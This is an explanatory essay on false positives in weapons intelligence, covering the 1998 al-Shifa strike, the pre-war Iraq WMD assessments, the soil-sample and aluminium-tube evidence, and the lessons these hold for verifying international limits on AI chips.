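# False positives in detecting hidden weapons: al-Shifa, Iraq and the lessons for limits on AI chips

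## What a false positive is, and what happened in Sudan and Iraq

A false positive, or false alarm, is a conclusion that something hidden exists when it does not. A doctor makes one by diagnosing a disease in a healthy patient, as does a government that accuses another state of hiding weapons it does not have. Such an accusation can lead to sanctions, a missile strike or a war.

Two American cases have left a long public record. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, because officials believed it was making an ingredient of nerve gas with Osama bin Laden's money. In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq. Its intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, and most of them had also concluded that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The team that searched Iraq after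 the invasion found no weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

A chip-limit regime is a proposed agreement to cap or track the AI chips that states and companies hold. It raises the same problem, because anyone looking for hidden compute (undeclared chips or data centres) would have to judge guilt from signs that innocent activity can also produce.

### Terms

The opposite of a false positive is a false negative, or miss, which is a failure to detect something hidden that exists, such as a secret weapons plant that inspectors overlook. An accuser who demands less proof will miss fewer cheats but accuse more innocents.

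The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real violations, before considering the evidence about any particular case. If 5 of every 100 plants on a watch list make banned chemicals, the base rate is 5%.

Dual-use things have both civilian and weapons uses, or both conventional and banned ones. For example, Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, Al Muthanna, made shampoo, disinfectant and simple pesticides on its production lines in 1989 and 1990, when the army had no immediate need for poison gas. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported this.

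A signature is an observable pattern that analysts treat as a sign of a particular activity. Before the war, American analysts associated water trucks with Iraqi chemical weapons, as Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, recalls in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*.

An accounting gap is the difference between what a party is believed to have had and what it can show it still has, has used or has destroyed. Because Iraq's accounts to UN inspectors had such gaps, American agencies inferred that Saddam Hussein had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles.

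### How far evidence should move a suspicion

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind. It is simplest in odds, the chance of guilt set against the chance of innocence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if it is innocent. Suppose an agency gives a 10% chance that a certain plant hides weapons work, which is odds of 1 to 9. The agency then finds evidence that is four times more probable if the plant is hiding weapons work than if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or about 31%.

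Suppose 100 plants are under suspicion and 10 of them are guilty. The evidence turns up at 8 of the 10 guilty plants (80%) and 18 of the 90 innocent ones (20%), so it is four times as likely to turn up at a guilty plant as at an innocent one. Yet only 8 of the 26 plants with the evidence are guilty, about 31%, which is much lower than people often expect. A plant with the evidence is still more than twice as likely to be innocent as guilty.

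The starting point matters as much as the evidence. The same discovery raises a suspicion of 50% to 80%, and a suspicion of 90% to about 97%. Two analysts can therefore read the same report, both reason correctly, and reach very different conclusions. They also need to consider how likely the evidence would be if the site were innocent. A secret weapons plant would be expected to have guards at its gate, but if ordinary factories post guards equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing guards should not change an analyst's suspicion.

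Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability from 31% to 64%, but a report that only repeats the first should leave it at 31%, no matter how many officials have read it.

### Sudan, 1998

On 7 August 1998 bin Laden's network, al-Qaeda, bombed the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. Former National Security Council staff later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the attacks killed 224 people and injured roughly five thousand. Intelligence soon linked bin Laden to the bombings, and the White House decided to strike his camps in Afghanistan with cruise missiles.

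Deciding whether to hit Sudan as well was harder. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004) has the fullest account of the debate. The CIA reported that a soil sample from near al-Shifa contained EMPTA, a chemical linked to the nerve agent VX. Two days before the embassy bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, had already written that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". Senior State Department officials believed they had reached a similar verdict independently, but according to the commission, they and Clarke's staff were probably relying on the same report.

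Inside the White House, Mary McCarthy, the council's senior director for intelligence programmes, was also cautious. She at first told the National Security Advisor, Sandy Berger, that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options, and called the link between bin Laden and the plant "rather uncertain". Berger later told the commission he had worried that they might spare al-Shifa and that someone might then release nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. Thirteen days after the bombings, he was understandably afraid of a false negative. That fear was a reason to act on weak evidence, but it did not make the evidence stronger.

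The missiles struck on 20 August. About thirteen hit the plant and killed the night watchman, according to Zill's *The Controversial U.S. Retaliatory Missile Strikes*, an article for the American television series Frontline. Two days later President Clinton told the country that the factory "was producing an ingredient essential for nerve gas", a statement quoted in the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010).

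Doubts followed within days. American officials had denied that the factory made medicines, but it did. Sudan let journalists into the ruins, where they saw thousands of medicine bottles and pill packages, as CBS News' *Sudan Plant* reported about a week after the strike. The officials had also tied the factory to Sudan's state military-industrial corporation, but as Zill notes, a Saudi businessman, Saleh Idris, had bought it months before the strike, and private investigators found no solid financial link between him and bin Laden. On 15 September Human Rights Watch (1998) urged Clinton to back a UN inspection of the site and to release the evidence. By 23 September Whitfield (1998), a critic in Congress, had read into the record a New York Times finding that some of the official explanations had "proved inaccurate" (*Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*).

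Nobody has proved that al-Shifa had no role in chemical weapons, and the missiles wrecked the building that inspectors would have needed to examine. Clinton, Berger and Clarke all told the 9/11 Commission that they had been right, and cited the soil evidence. The former council staff also defend the strike, partly because an al-Qaeda defector testified about chemical weapons work at another site in Khartoum, a few miles away. The owners sued, but the D.C. Circuit rejected their case in 2010 without ruling on the facts, holding that courts may not second-guess such a military decision. The commission had reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment.

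### Iraq, 1991 to 2004

The suspicion of Iraq was far better founded. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used more than 100,000 chemical munitions against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. When the UN ordered it to disarm in April 1991, after the Gulf War, it held back chemical weapons and made false declarations, as the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed. In November 1990 American agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the war inspectors and defectors revealed a nuclear programme much larger and closer to a bomb than any intelligence service had thought. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, describes how strongly that mistake influenced analysts for years. The commission did not fault them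 for suspecting that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes, and given this history it would have been odd to start from a low probability that it had.

Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, without inspectors present. Neither the analysts nor most Iraqi officials knew this. The last inspectors from UNSCOM, the first UN inspection body for Iraq, left in December 1998.

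- October 2002: the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint written judgement. In the National Intelligence Estimate's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) they held that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. Most of them also held that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade.
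- November 2002: the UN Security Council gave Iraq what it called a "final opportunity" to comply, as the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* records. Inspectors from UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency resumed work on 27 November.
- December 2002: Iraq handed over a declaration of 12,000 pages and maintained that it had no banned weapons. The inspectors found the declaration incomplete.
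- By mid-March 2003: the two bodies had carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites, by the count of the Congressional Research Service (2003). They had found no stockpiles, though they could not account for all of Iraq's old weapons.
- 18 and 19 March 2003: the UN withdrew its inspectors, and the next day the armed action began, according to Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*. Hans Blix was the head of UNMOVIC.
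- May 2003 to September 2004: the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and set out its findings in the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). (The DCI was the Director of Central Intelligence.)

The group found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and no credible sign that Iraq had made any since 1991. It found no biological stockpile and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme. It did conclude that Saddam meant to return to chemical weapons once sanctions had gone, so the agencies had misjudged what he possessed rather than what he wanted. The WMD Commission wrote of the estimate's main conclusions about Iraq's arsenal: "These assessments were all wrong." Almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq's missiles could fly farther than the UN allowed.

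### Wrong, overconfident, misrepresented

Arguments about both cases tend to run together three complaints that need separate evidence.

A judgement is wrong if it does not match the facts, but being wrong does not prove that it was badly reasoned. Someone who reasons perfectly and gives each of ten propositions a 70% chance of being true should expect about three to be false.

A judgement is overconfident if its holders are surer than their evidence warrants, even if they turn out to be right. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but conceded that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of its programmes. They had relied on untested assumptions and poorly vetted sources. According to Laipson's report of his remarks, Silberman later called it a "grave, grave mistake" to go from Saddam's past behaviour to a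 "90 percent certainty". The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question, writing that Iraq might be pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme but that the evidence was inadequate to support that judgement. The bureau still believed that Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort, so it erred in the same direction as the other agencies, but it was much less sure, which would have been very useful for a reader deciding on war to know.

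The third complaint is misrepresentation, meaning that the public hears a firmer conclusion than the analysts reached. Sometimes a small edit is enough to cause this. The classified estimate begins "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins with the same sentence but omits "We judge that", which presents an inference as a fact. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the passages that the public text lacked. Politicians went further. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* (2005) points out that the president and other officials made definitive statements that the estimate, with its many caveats, did not appear to support. The WMD Commission found that political pressure had not skewed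 the analysts' assessments, but it did not examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, so its finding does not address this complaint.

The distinction is just as useful for Sudan, where some of the three complaints are much better supported than others. Misrepresentation is the best documented. Even the strike's defenders in The New York Review of Books concede that senior officials spoke of chemical weapons production when the intelligence showed only that EMPTA was present. Overconfidence is nearly as clear, given McCarthy's warning and the fact that two supposedly separate verdicts relied on a single report. Whether the judgement was also wrong depends mostly on what was in the soil.

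## Chemical samples: the soil taken near al-Shifa

The value of a soil test as evidence depends on where people dig, how they store the soil, what they test it for and how they interpret a positive result. These choices are easy to overlook because a chemical test looks like the strongest evidence an accuser can have. About a week after the missiles hit al-Shifa, the weapons expert Amy Smithson told CBS News that "Soil samples don't lie". American officials linked the soil to Osama bin Laden in several steps, most of them weaker than the chemistry.

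### EMPTA, VX and an insecticide

EMPTA (O-ethyl methylphosphonothioic acid) is used to make the nerve agent VX and is not itself a weapon. VX kills by blocking the enzyme that lets muscles relax after each nerve signal. EMPTA supplies the phosphorus half of the VX molecule, and a chemist who has it needs only to attach a nitrogen-bearing side chain. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, former National Security Council staff who defended the strike in The New York Review of Books, therefore place EMPTA near the end of the production process. They add that Iraq was the only VX producer to use a method involving EMPTA.

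The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers the weapons themselves and their closest relatives, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. EMPTA is on Schedule 2 because it has a methyl group bonded to phosphorus and such compounds have few legitimate uses, as the chemist George Bizzigotti explained in newsgroup posts (Bizzigotti (1998), in *Oooops?*). Members may make Schedule 2 chemicals for peaceful purposes, subject to declarations and inspections. Sudan did not join until 25 May 1999, nine months after the strike, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Sudan Accedes to CWC* (1999).

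On 25 August 1998 an unnamed American official told reporters that EMPTA had "no commercial applications" and was not a by-product of anything else, as reported in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Strikes Afghanistan and Sudan, Claims Sudanese Target CW-Related* (1998). Some experts objected within days. Mike Hiskey, a chemist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times that pesticides and herbicides used such chemicals, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet that was quoting the newspaper. The site also quoted a spokesman for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. He said that EMPTA could have limited commercial uses, such as killing fungus and microbes.

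Bizzigotti thought it very unlikely that the EMPTA had an innocent origin. Its carbon-phosphorus bond is hard to make, and none of the drugs made in Sudan contained such a bond. Making EMPTA from the closest chemical that a drug factory might legitimately hold takes three reactions, one of them difficult, so nobody would make it by accident.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A chemical can have a minor use somewhere in the world without that use explaining its presence in Khartoum. In a 2001 book, Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, accepted that EMPTA could conceivably exist for other reasons but found none of them plausible at this site. The official who had ruled out every commercial application claimed more than he needed to, which made the whole case look worse when somebody found an exception.

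Hank Ellison, who had run chemical and biological programmes at an army base in the 1980s, suggested instead that the laboratory had mistaken the insecticide fonofos for EMPTA. Farmers could buy fonofos in Africa, and it has a similar phosphorus core. But it has an ethyl group where EMPTA has a methyl group, and it also has a bulky phenyl ring. The usual instrument for this work separates the chemicals in a sample and then weighs their fragments. Even if the ring had come off in the soil, the remainder would be heavier than EMPTA by one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, and Bizzigotti could hardly imagine the instrument failing to distinguish them.

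Bizzigotti suspected that Ellison was thinking of army field kits. Their designers accept some false alarms so that soldiers get their masks on in time, but the Khartoum test was not that urgent. He added that if anyone had sprayed fonofos near the plant, he would have expected Sudan to announce it loudly. I find no good reply to this in the critics' writing, though Bizzigotti was relying on newspaper reports and had to assume that the laboratory had used proper instruments.

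### What happened to the sample

According to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News, a CIA operative took the soil about two months before the strike, and a laboratory analysed it about a month later. The exact spot is unclear. In April 2000 President Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target in Sudan. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) drafted a secret reply, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, which has since been declassified and places the sample "adjacent to" the plant. Other accounts put it outside the front gate or across the road. In all of these versions, the soil came from ground where a passing lorry could also have spilled something.

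Critics complained that the CIA had used only one laboratory, and Benjamin and Simon did not deny it, though an official told The Washington Post that a private American laboratory had received several samples. About a month before the strike, an internal CIA memo recommended collecting more soil at the site before reaching conclusions.

The delay before testing is hard to explain, because EMPTA seems to break down quickly in soil. A European laboratory working for the plant's owner added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% after five days. At that rate, less than one part in ten billion would remain after a month. Decay in soil may not be so regular, and cold or dry storage would slow it, so this does not prove that the CIA's laboratory was wrong. But it does suggest that the operative dug soon after the EMPTA reached the ground and that somebody then stored the soil well.

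If the plant had leaked EMPTA week after week, the timing would be less of a coincidence. But EMPTA breaks down into a related acid, EMPA, which probably lasts for years, so such a plant should have had plenty of EMPA in its ground and drains. An outside chemist would therefore want to know how much of each chemical the CIA's soil sample contained and how the agency had stored the sample, but officials released almost nothing beyond the result.

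US officials had a reason for secrecy, at least at first. Benjamin and Simon write that publicity could have endangered the operative and led weapons makers everywhere to guard their plants more closely. But much of that damage was done once officials had publicly disclosed the soil sample. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States still refused to let anyone else analyse it.

### From the soil to bin Laden

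The soil sample could justify the strike only if it contained EMPTA, the EMPTA came from al-Shifa, someone wanted it for weapons, and those weapons had some connection with bin Laden. As an illustration, if each of these were 80% likely given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

The presence of EMPTA has the best support. Pillar wrote that soil from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain it. A contaminated instrument or a chemical common in Sudanese dust would probably have produced positive results at those sites too.

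Its origin is much less certain. The State Department declared on 21 August that it was "confident" the facility was involved in producing chemical weapons agents, but soil from outside a plant cannot show whether a chemical was made there, stored there or only shipped through. Pillar conceded that the intelligence did not show what role, if any, al-Shifa had played, and White House officials later said only that it might have been a storage or transshipment point. The owner's lawyers hired Kroll Associates, a firm of private investigators, who interviewed employees and Western consultants. *Experts Find No Arms Chemicals at Bombed Sudan Plant* (Risen and Johnston, 1999) reports that the investigators found no evidence of heavy guarding or of areas closed to outsiders.

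Jamal al-Fadl, the al-Qaeda defector, testified that he had visited a building in Hilat Koko, another part of Khartoum, in 1993 or early 1994, and that companions had told him people were trying to make chemical weapons there. His evidence was second-hand and several years old by the time of the strike. Benjamin and Simon think it most plausible that both sites were involved, with EMPTA perhaps made at one and moved to the other. That is possible, but they cite no evidence of a transfer, and if Hilat Koko was a weapons site, the EMPTA could have come from there instead, since it is only a few miles from al-Shifa. Al-Fadl's testimony therefore supports suspicion of Sudan more than suspicion of al-Shifa in particular.

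Officials used the soil both as evidence of a nerve-gas ingredient and as evidence that al-Shifa belonged to a weapons maker. They said the plant was part of the Military Industrial Corporation, the state body they held responsible for Sudan's chemical weapons. In the summary of the reply they drafted for Clinton, Clarke and McCarthy listed the soil and this connection as separate grounds for the strike. Two pages later, they explained that the agencies had inferred the connection partly from the soil, along with the corporation's chemical weapons work and bin Laden's links to the corporation. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the two grounds were independent.

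The evidence linking bin Laden to al-Shifa did include some independent reports. One of his money managers, who defected to Saudi Arabia in early 1998, claimed that bin Laden had invested in the plant. Another source alleged that he owned it outright. Clarke and McCarthy also mentioned that the plant's general manager lived in a Khartoum house where bin Laden had once lived, which is suggestive but would be a weak reason for a missile strike.

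Officials did not know at the time of the strike that Saleh Idris owned the plant. Afterwards, sources described him as a financial front man for bin Laden and as a member of al-Qaeda's governing council, while a few others denied any link. Kroll found no direct link between the two men but reported that Idris had dealings with the Military Industrial Corporation through his other companies, though not through al-Shifa. Kroll was working for Idris's lawyers, so its conclusions deserve some caution. The Independent's *Factory bombed by US was not terror plant* reports that the firm judged the American information to be incorrect, out of date or based on false inferences. Anything officials learned about Idris after the strike could not have been a reason for ordering it.

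The Iraqi connection is harder to dismiss. Clarke and McCarthy wrote that Iraqi chemical warfare personnel were working in Khartoum, that al-Shifa's managers had direct contact with officials from Iraq's VX programme, and that Sudan could probably not have made VX without foreign help. If the EMPTA was real, Iraq was the obvious source of the recipe. But al-Shifa also had an ordinary reason to talk to Iraqis, a contract to supply them with veterinary drugs under the UN's oil-for-food programme. Clarke and McCarthy noted that, according to the UN, the plant never delivered the drugs, whereas Kroll reported that it did export to Iraq and found no chemical weapons link. Meetings with Iraqi officials would be fairly likely whether or not the plant was involved with VX. Meetings with VX specialists would be stronger evidence, but the declassified pages include neither the names nor the subject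 of the talks.

### Thomas Tullius's tests

In late October 1998, two months after the strike, a team collected 13 samples of soil, sludge and debris from the ruins and grounds. Thomas Tullius, who chaired the chemistry department at Boston University, designed and supervised the project for the owner's lawyers. Some samples came from inside the buildings, where debris had partly sheltered them from the rain. One came from an intact septic tank, which Tullius described as a historical record of what had gone down the plant's drains. The laboratory found neither EMPTA nor EMPA in any of the samples.

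American officials replied that the bombing and the rains could have dispersed the evidence. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin added that firefighters had also soaked the site, that Idris had paid for the tests, and that Tullius had neither gone to Sudan himself nor published his findings. These are fair points. Eric Reeves, the literary scholar who had started the exchange, also had reason to think it extraordinary that Benjamin and Simon had left the tests out of their original article.

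The tests could not show whether the CIA's soil had contained EMPTA, since nobody gave Tullius a sample of that soil. They are better evidence about whether al-Shifa had made the chemical. Rain might wash EMPTA out of a yard, but it is less likely to remove it from a sealed tank, and a factory that made EMPTA regularly would probably have washed some of it down the drain. A brief period of storage, or a spill in the road outside, might have left nothing for the team to find. The results are therefore strong evidence against regular production, but only slight evidence against the weaker claim that officials later retreated to.

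### Doubts, defences and damage

Michael Barletta, at the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reviewed the public evidence in 1998. He concluded that al-Shifa had probably played no part in chemical weapons development, though he said a small amount of a VX ingredient might once have passed through or near it. The Sudanese government circulated the study at the UN (Sudan's UN mission, *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998)).

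Analysts in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research also wrote a report questioning the attack and the link to bin Laden, according to Encyclopedia.pub, and their superiors reportedly kept it from circulating. At a February 1999 briefing, a U.S. Department of Defense (1999) spokesman guessed that there were as many opinions on the evidence as people in the building, and he denied that the Defense Intelligence Agency had produced a critical report.

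Those who had ordered the strike continued to defend it. In an October 1998 article, later quoted by The Washington Times (2005), Berger wrote that, given what they knew, failing to act would have been "the height of irresponsibility". He cited bin Laden's wish to kill Americans, his search for chemical weapons and the EMPTA. McCarthy had urged caution before the strike, but by April 2000 she and Clarke thought that, on balance, the CIA's claim was valid, according to the 9/11 Commission's notes. In their draft for the president, they still acknowledged the "somewhat inferential nature of our suspicions" and called the information incomplete but persuasive.

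An international inspection might have settled part of the argument. Sudan asked for one within days, and Smithson, who believed the American account, urged Washington to accept. Human Rights Watch wanted inspectors to visit other suspected sites in Sudan too, which could have included Hilat Koko. But the United States rejected a UN investigation, and the Security Council never took up Sudan's request, as Human Rights Watch later noted.

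The courts did not examine the evidence either. Idris's company sought $50 million in compensation, but in 2004 a federal appeals court held that judges could not review the president's decision to treat the plant as enemy property. In the case that ended in 2010, the owners asked the D.C. Circuit for less, including a retraction of the statements that tied them to bin Laden and chemical weapons, and lost again. The Treasury had frozen Idris's assets after the strike but released them when he sued. Many people took this as an admission of error, but officials said they were only protecting intelligence they would have had to reveal in court. One of Idris's lawyers complained of having to prove "a series of negatives", a problem shared by anyone falsely accused of hiding something.

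The missiles killed the watchman and destroyed a major source of medicine. Barletta, drawing on press reports, wrote that al-Shifa had employed more than 300 people and supplied 50 to 60% of Sudan's pharmaceutical needs, including drugs for malaria and tuberculosis and a treatment for parasites in livestock. Even Benjamin and Simon thought the United States should have offered to make up the shortfall.

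Nobody knows how many people died for lack of those drugs. Werner Daum, who had been Germany's ambassador to Sudan, suggested in 2001 that several tens of thousands was a reasonable guess. A real estimate would need to establish how much of the lost supply other factories and imports replaced, how quickly, and how many patients went untreated. The loss of so much medicine in a poor country at war may well have killed people, but Daum's figure should not be cited as a count.

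### Soil from a Kurdish village

Soil samples can provide much stronger evidence than they did in Khartoum. Witnesses said that Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish village of Birjinni on 25 August 1988, and that villagers then struggled to breathe, blistered and vomited. At least four died. Iraq denied using gas. In June 1992 a forensic team from two human rights groups visited the village and took three samples from each of four bomb craters. The British defence laboratory at Porton Down analysed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993).

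Six samples, from two of the craters, contained mustard gas or its breakdown products. The other six contained the remains of a nerve agent, including isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which the chemists regarded as unique to sarin. They looked for sarin's breakdown products because sarin itself degrades quickly. According to Rouhi, the compound was still present at 6 to 200 parts per billion after four years. Chemists expected EMPA to have survived at al-Shifa because it closely resembles this compound.

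Human Rights Watch published a record of every handover of its soil samples, so a sceptic could see who had held them and when. An archaeologist bagged and labelled the soil in the village and gave it to a colleague the same day. It then travelled by luggage and courier through New York, Oklahoma, Boston and Leeds, and reached a locked refrigerator at Porton Down in October 1992. A named scientist opened it there the following February.

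The inference was also much shorter, because nobody had to guess what the chemical was for. The soil came from inside bomb craters, and witnesses and doctors had described the symptoms of a gas attack years before anyone tested the soil.

Birjinni also shows that a negative result can be weak evidence that a chemical was never present. The team found no trace of either gas in samples from the graves of two victims, although it tested only a few grams of clothing. *Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail* (New Scientist, 1993) reported that soil from other parts of the region where Iraq had used chemical weapons was clean by then. Porton Down's chemists said that residues could last for years at points of high initial contamination. At al-Shifa, Tullius's team had no crater to mark where such a point might be.

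### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia, which it blamed on the Soviet Union and its allies. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and there were similar reports from Cambodia. The physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which a laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce.

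The laboratory evidence proved weak. Most of the positive results came from one university laboratory, and government chemists in the United States and Britain could not confirm them when they tested other samples. Investigators had also collected too few comparison samples to know how much of the toxin occurred naturally in the area. Scientists then examined the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they were mostly pollen.

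Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers to defecate in flight. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they would after a bee had digested them. In 1984 the researchers went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. American officials suggested that the attackers had deliberately mixed pollen into the poison. Bee droppings would explain the spots, but not every illness that refugees described. The US government never formally withdrew the accusation, and some researchers still think that chemical attacks of some kind took place.

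The lack of comparison samples is a more useful lesson than the bees. A laboratory can correctly detect a toxin on a leaf, and the result can still mislead people if nobody has tested leaves from places where no aircraft flew.

### Handling a sample so that others can believe it

Each rule for handling samples is meant to exclude a particular innocent explanation. A custody record, listing everyone who held the sample, makes it harder to claim that someone swapped or contaminated it. Control samples from similar, unsuspected ground show whether the chemical is common in the area. Blanks, clean samples put through the same containers and instruments, show whether the equipment is dirty. It also helps if the laboratory does not know which samples are which.

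Testing a sample at several laboratories guards against a mistake by any one of them. If each laboratory wrongly reports a chemical in 1 out of 50 clean samples, and their errors are independent, two laboratories will both do so in only 1 out of 2,500. The OPCW therefore sends samples to at least two laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. Using more laboratories does not help if the sample was contaminated with EMPTA before it reached them, because they will all find it.

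Splitting a sample goes further, since it lets the accused test the same material. After the attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, the Syrian government gave the OPCW soil and metal fragments that it said an unnamed volunteer had collected there. A Syrian government laboratory and a laboratory designated by the OPCW each tested part of the material, and both found sarin in soil from the crater, according to al-bab's *Syria agrees that Sarin was used in Khan Sheikhoun*. The custody record was poor, consisting largely of the volunteer's story and a video of the collection. Syria could not easily accuse its own chemists of inventing the result, but its foreign ministry still dismissed the OPCW's report.

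Benjamin and Simon object that a spy cannot work to the standards of a court. They are right about collection, since a lone operative in Khartoum could not have brought witnesses or asked the plant's managers to sign for the soil. But their objection does not apply to the laboratory analysis. Once the soil was in the United States, the CIA could have divided it, hidden blanks among the portions and sent them to a second laboratory without telling anyone where they came from. It had about a month to do this between the analysis and the strike.

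## Purchases and documents: Iraq's aluminium tubes and the Niger papers

The public case that Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb relied heavily on claims about two purchases. Iraq had tried to import tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes, and it had supposedly agreed to buy uranium from Niger. Analysts disagreed about what Iraq wanted the tubes for. Uranium would have had no plausible civilian use in Iraq, but the papers describing the sale were forged. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fullest account of both disputes.

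### What a centrifuge rotor must be like

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a uranium bomb needs a high concentration of the slightly lighter uranium-235. A gas centrifuge separates the two. Its main part is the rotor, a closed tube of uranium hexafluoride gas that spins around its long axis. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. Heating one end makes the gas circulate along the tube, so that uranium-235 collects at the other end. A single machine enriches very little uranium, so a plant connects thousands of them in a cascade.

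Doubling the speed of the rotor's wall gives 16 times as much separation, according to *All Spun Up*, a Federation of American Scientists tutorial on centrifuges. To spin fast, the rotor must be very strong for its weight and almost perfectly balanced, with a wall typically about a millimetre thick. Designers make rotors from strong aluminium, a special steel called maraging steel, or carbon fibre. A rocket casing also has to be strong and light, but it must withstand the pressure of burning propellant, so a thicker wall suits it well.

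### The tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was seeking 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6 aluminium, a very hard alloy. Some later requests were for more than 100,000. Each tube was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with a wall 3.3 mm thick and an anodised coating to protect against corrosion.

In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003), the nuclear analyst David Albright traced the order from a Baghdad trader to a Jordanian company, an Australian supplier and a factory in China. The factory shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001, and Jordan seized them on arrival. The supplier told Albright that the factory's managers said the United States had been ready to use military force to stop the shipment.

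The measurements below come from the Senate committee. Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams were early centrifuge designers, and the Zippe rotor shown is the one closest to the Iraqi tubes.

| | Tubes Iraq ordered | Tubes for Iraq's 81 mm rocket | Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | 2000-series aluminium | Duralumin, an older aluminium alloy |
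| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |

The tubes Iraq ordered matched those in the rocket on every listed specification. Iraq had copied the rocket from the Italian Medusa, and in 1996 it declared to inspectors that it still held more than 66,000 of the tubes.

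To make Zippe rotors, Iraqi engineers would have had to shorten the tubes and machine away more than two-thirds of the wall thickness. That would have ruined the smooth inner surface Iraq had asked for, and probably the anodised coating too. Zippe told the Energy Department's analysts that he had not anodised his own rotors. Anodising is standard for missiles.

The Beams rotor is a closer match in length and wall thickness. But Iraq had tried a Beams-type machine in the late 1980s and abandoned it in 1989, before putting uranium gas into it. Iraq then moved on, with German help, to much better designs, including a carbon-fibre rotor about 145 mm across. Using the tubes would have meant starting again with a worse machine.

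### Who argued what

The CIA reached its view early, writing on 10 April 2001 that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department, which had the government's main centrifuge experts, replied the next day that a conventional weapon was more likely, though it could not yet name one that fitted exactly. By 9 May it had found a match, the 81 mm rocket.

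That discovery should have changed the debate, but between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more assessments of the tubes without adding any new technical argument. Most went only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not see them. The CIA claimed that the tubes matched Zippe's design and that their specifications far exceeded those of any known conventional weapon. A chart in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate left out Iraq's rocket and gave the wall thickness in Zippe's design as up to 2.8 mm, although Energy Department analysts had repeatedly told the CIA that it was 1 mm.

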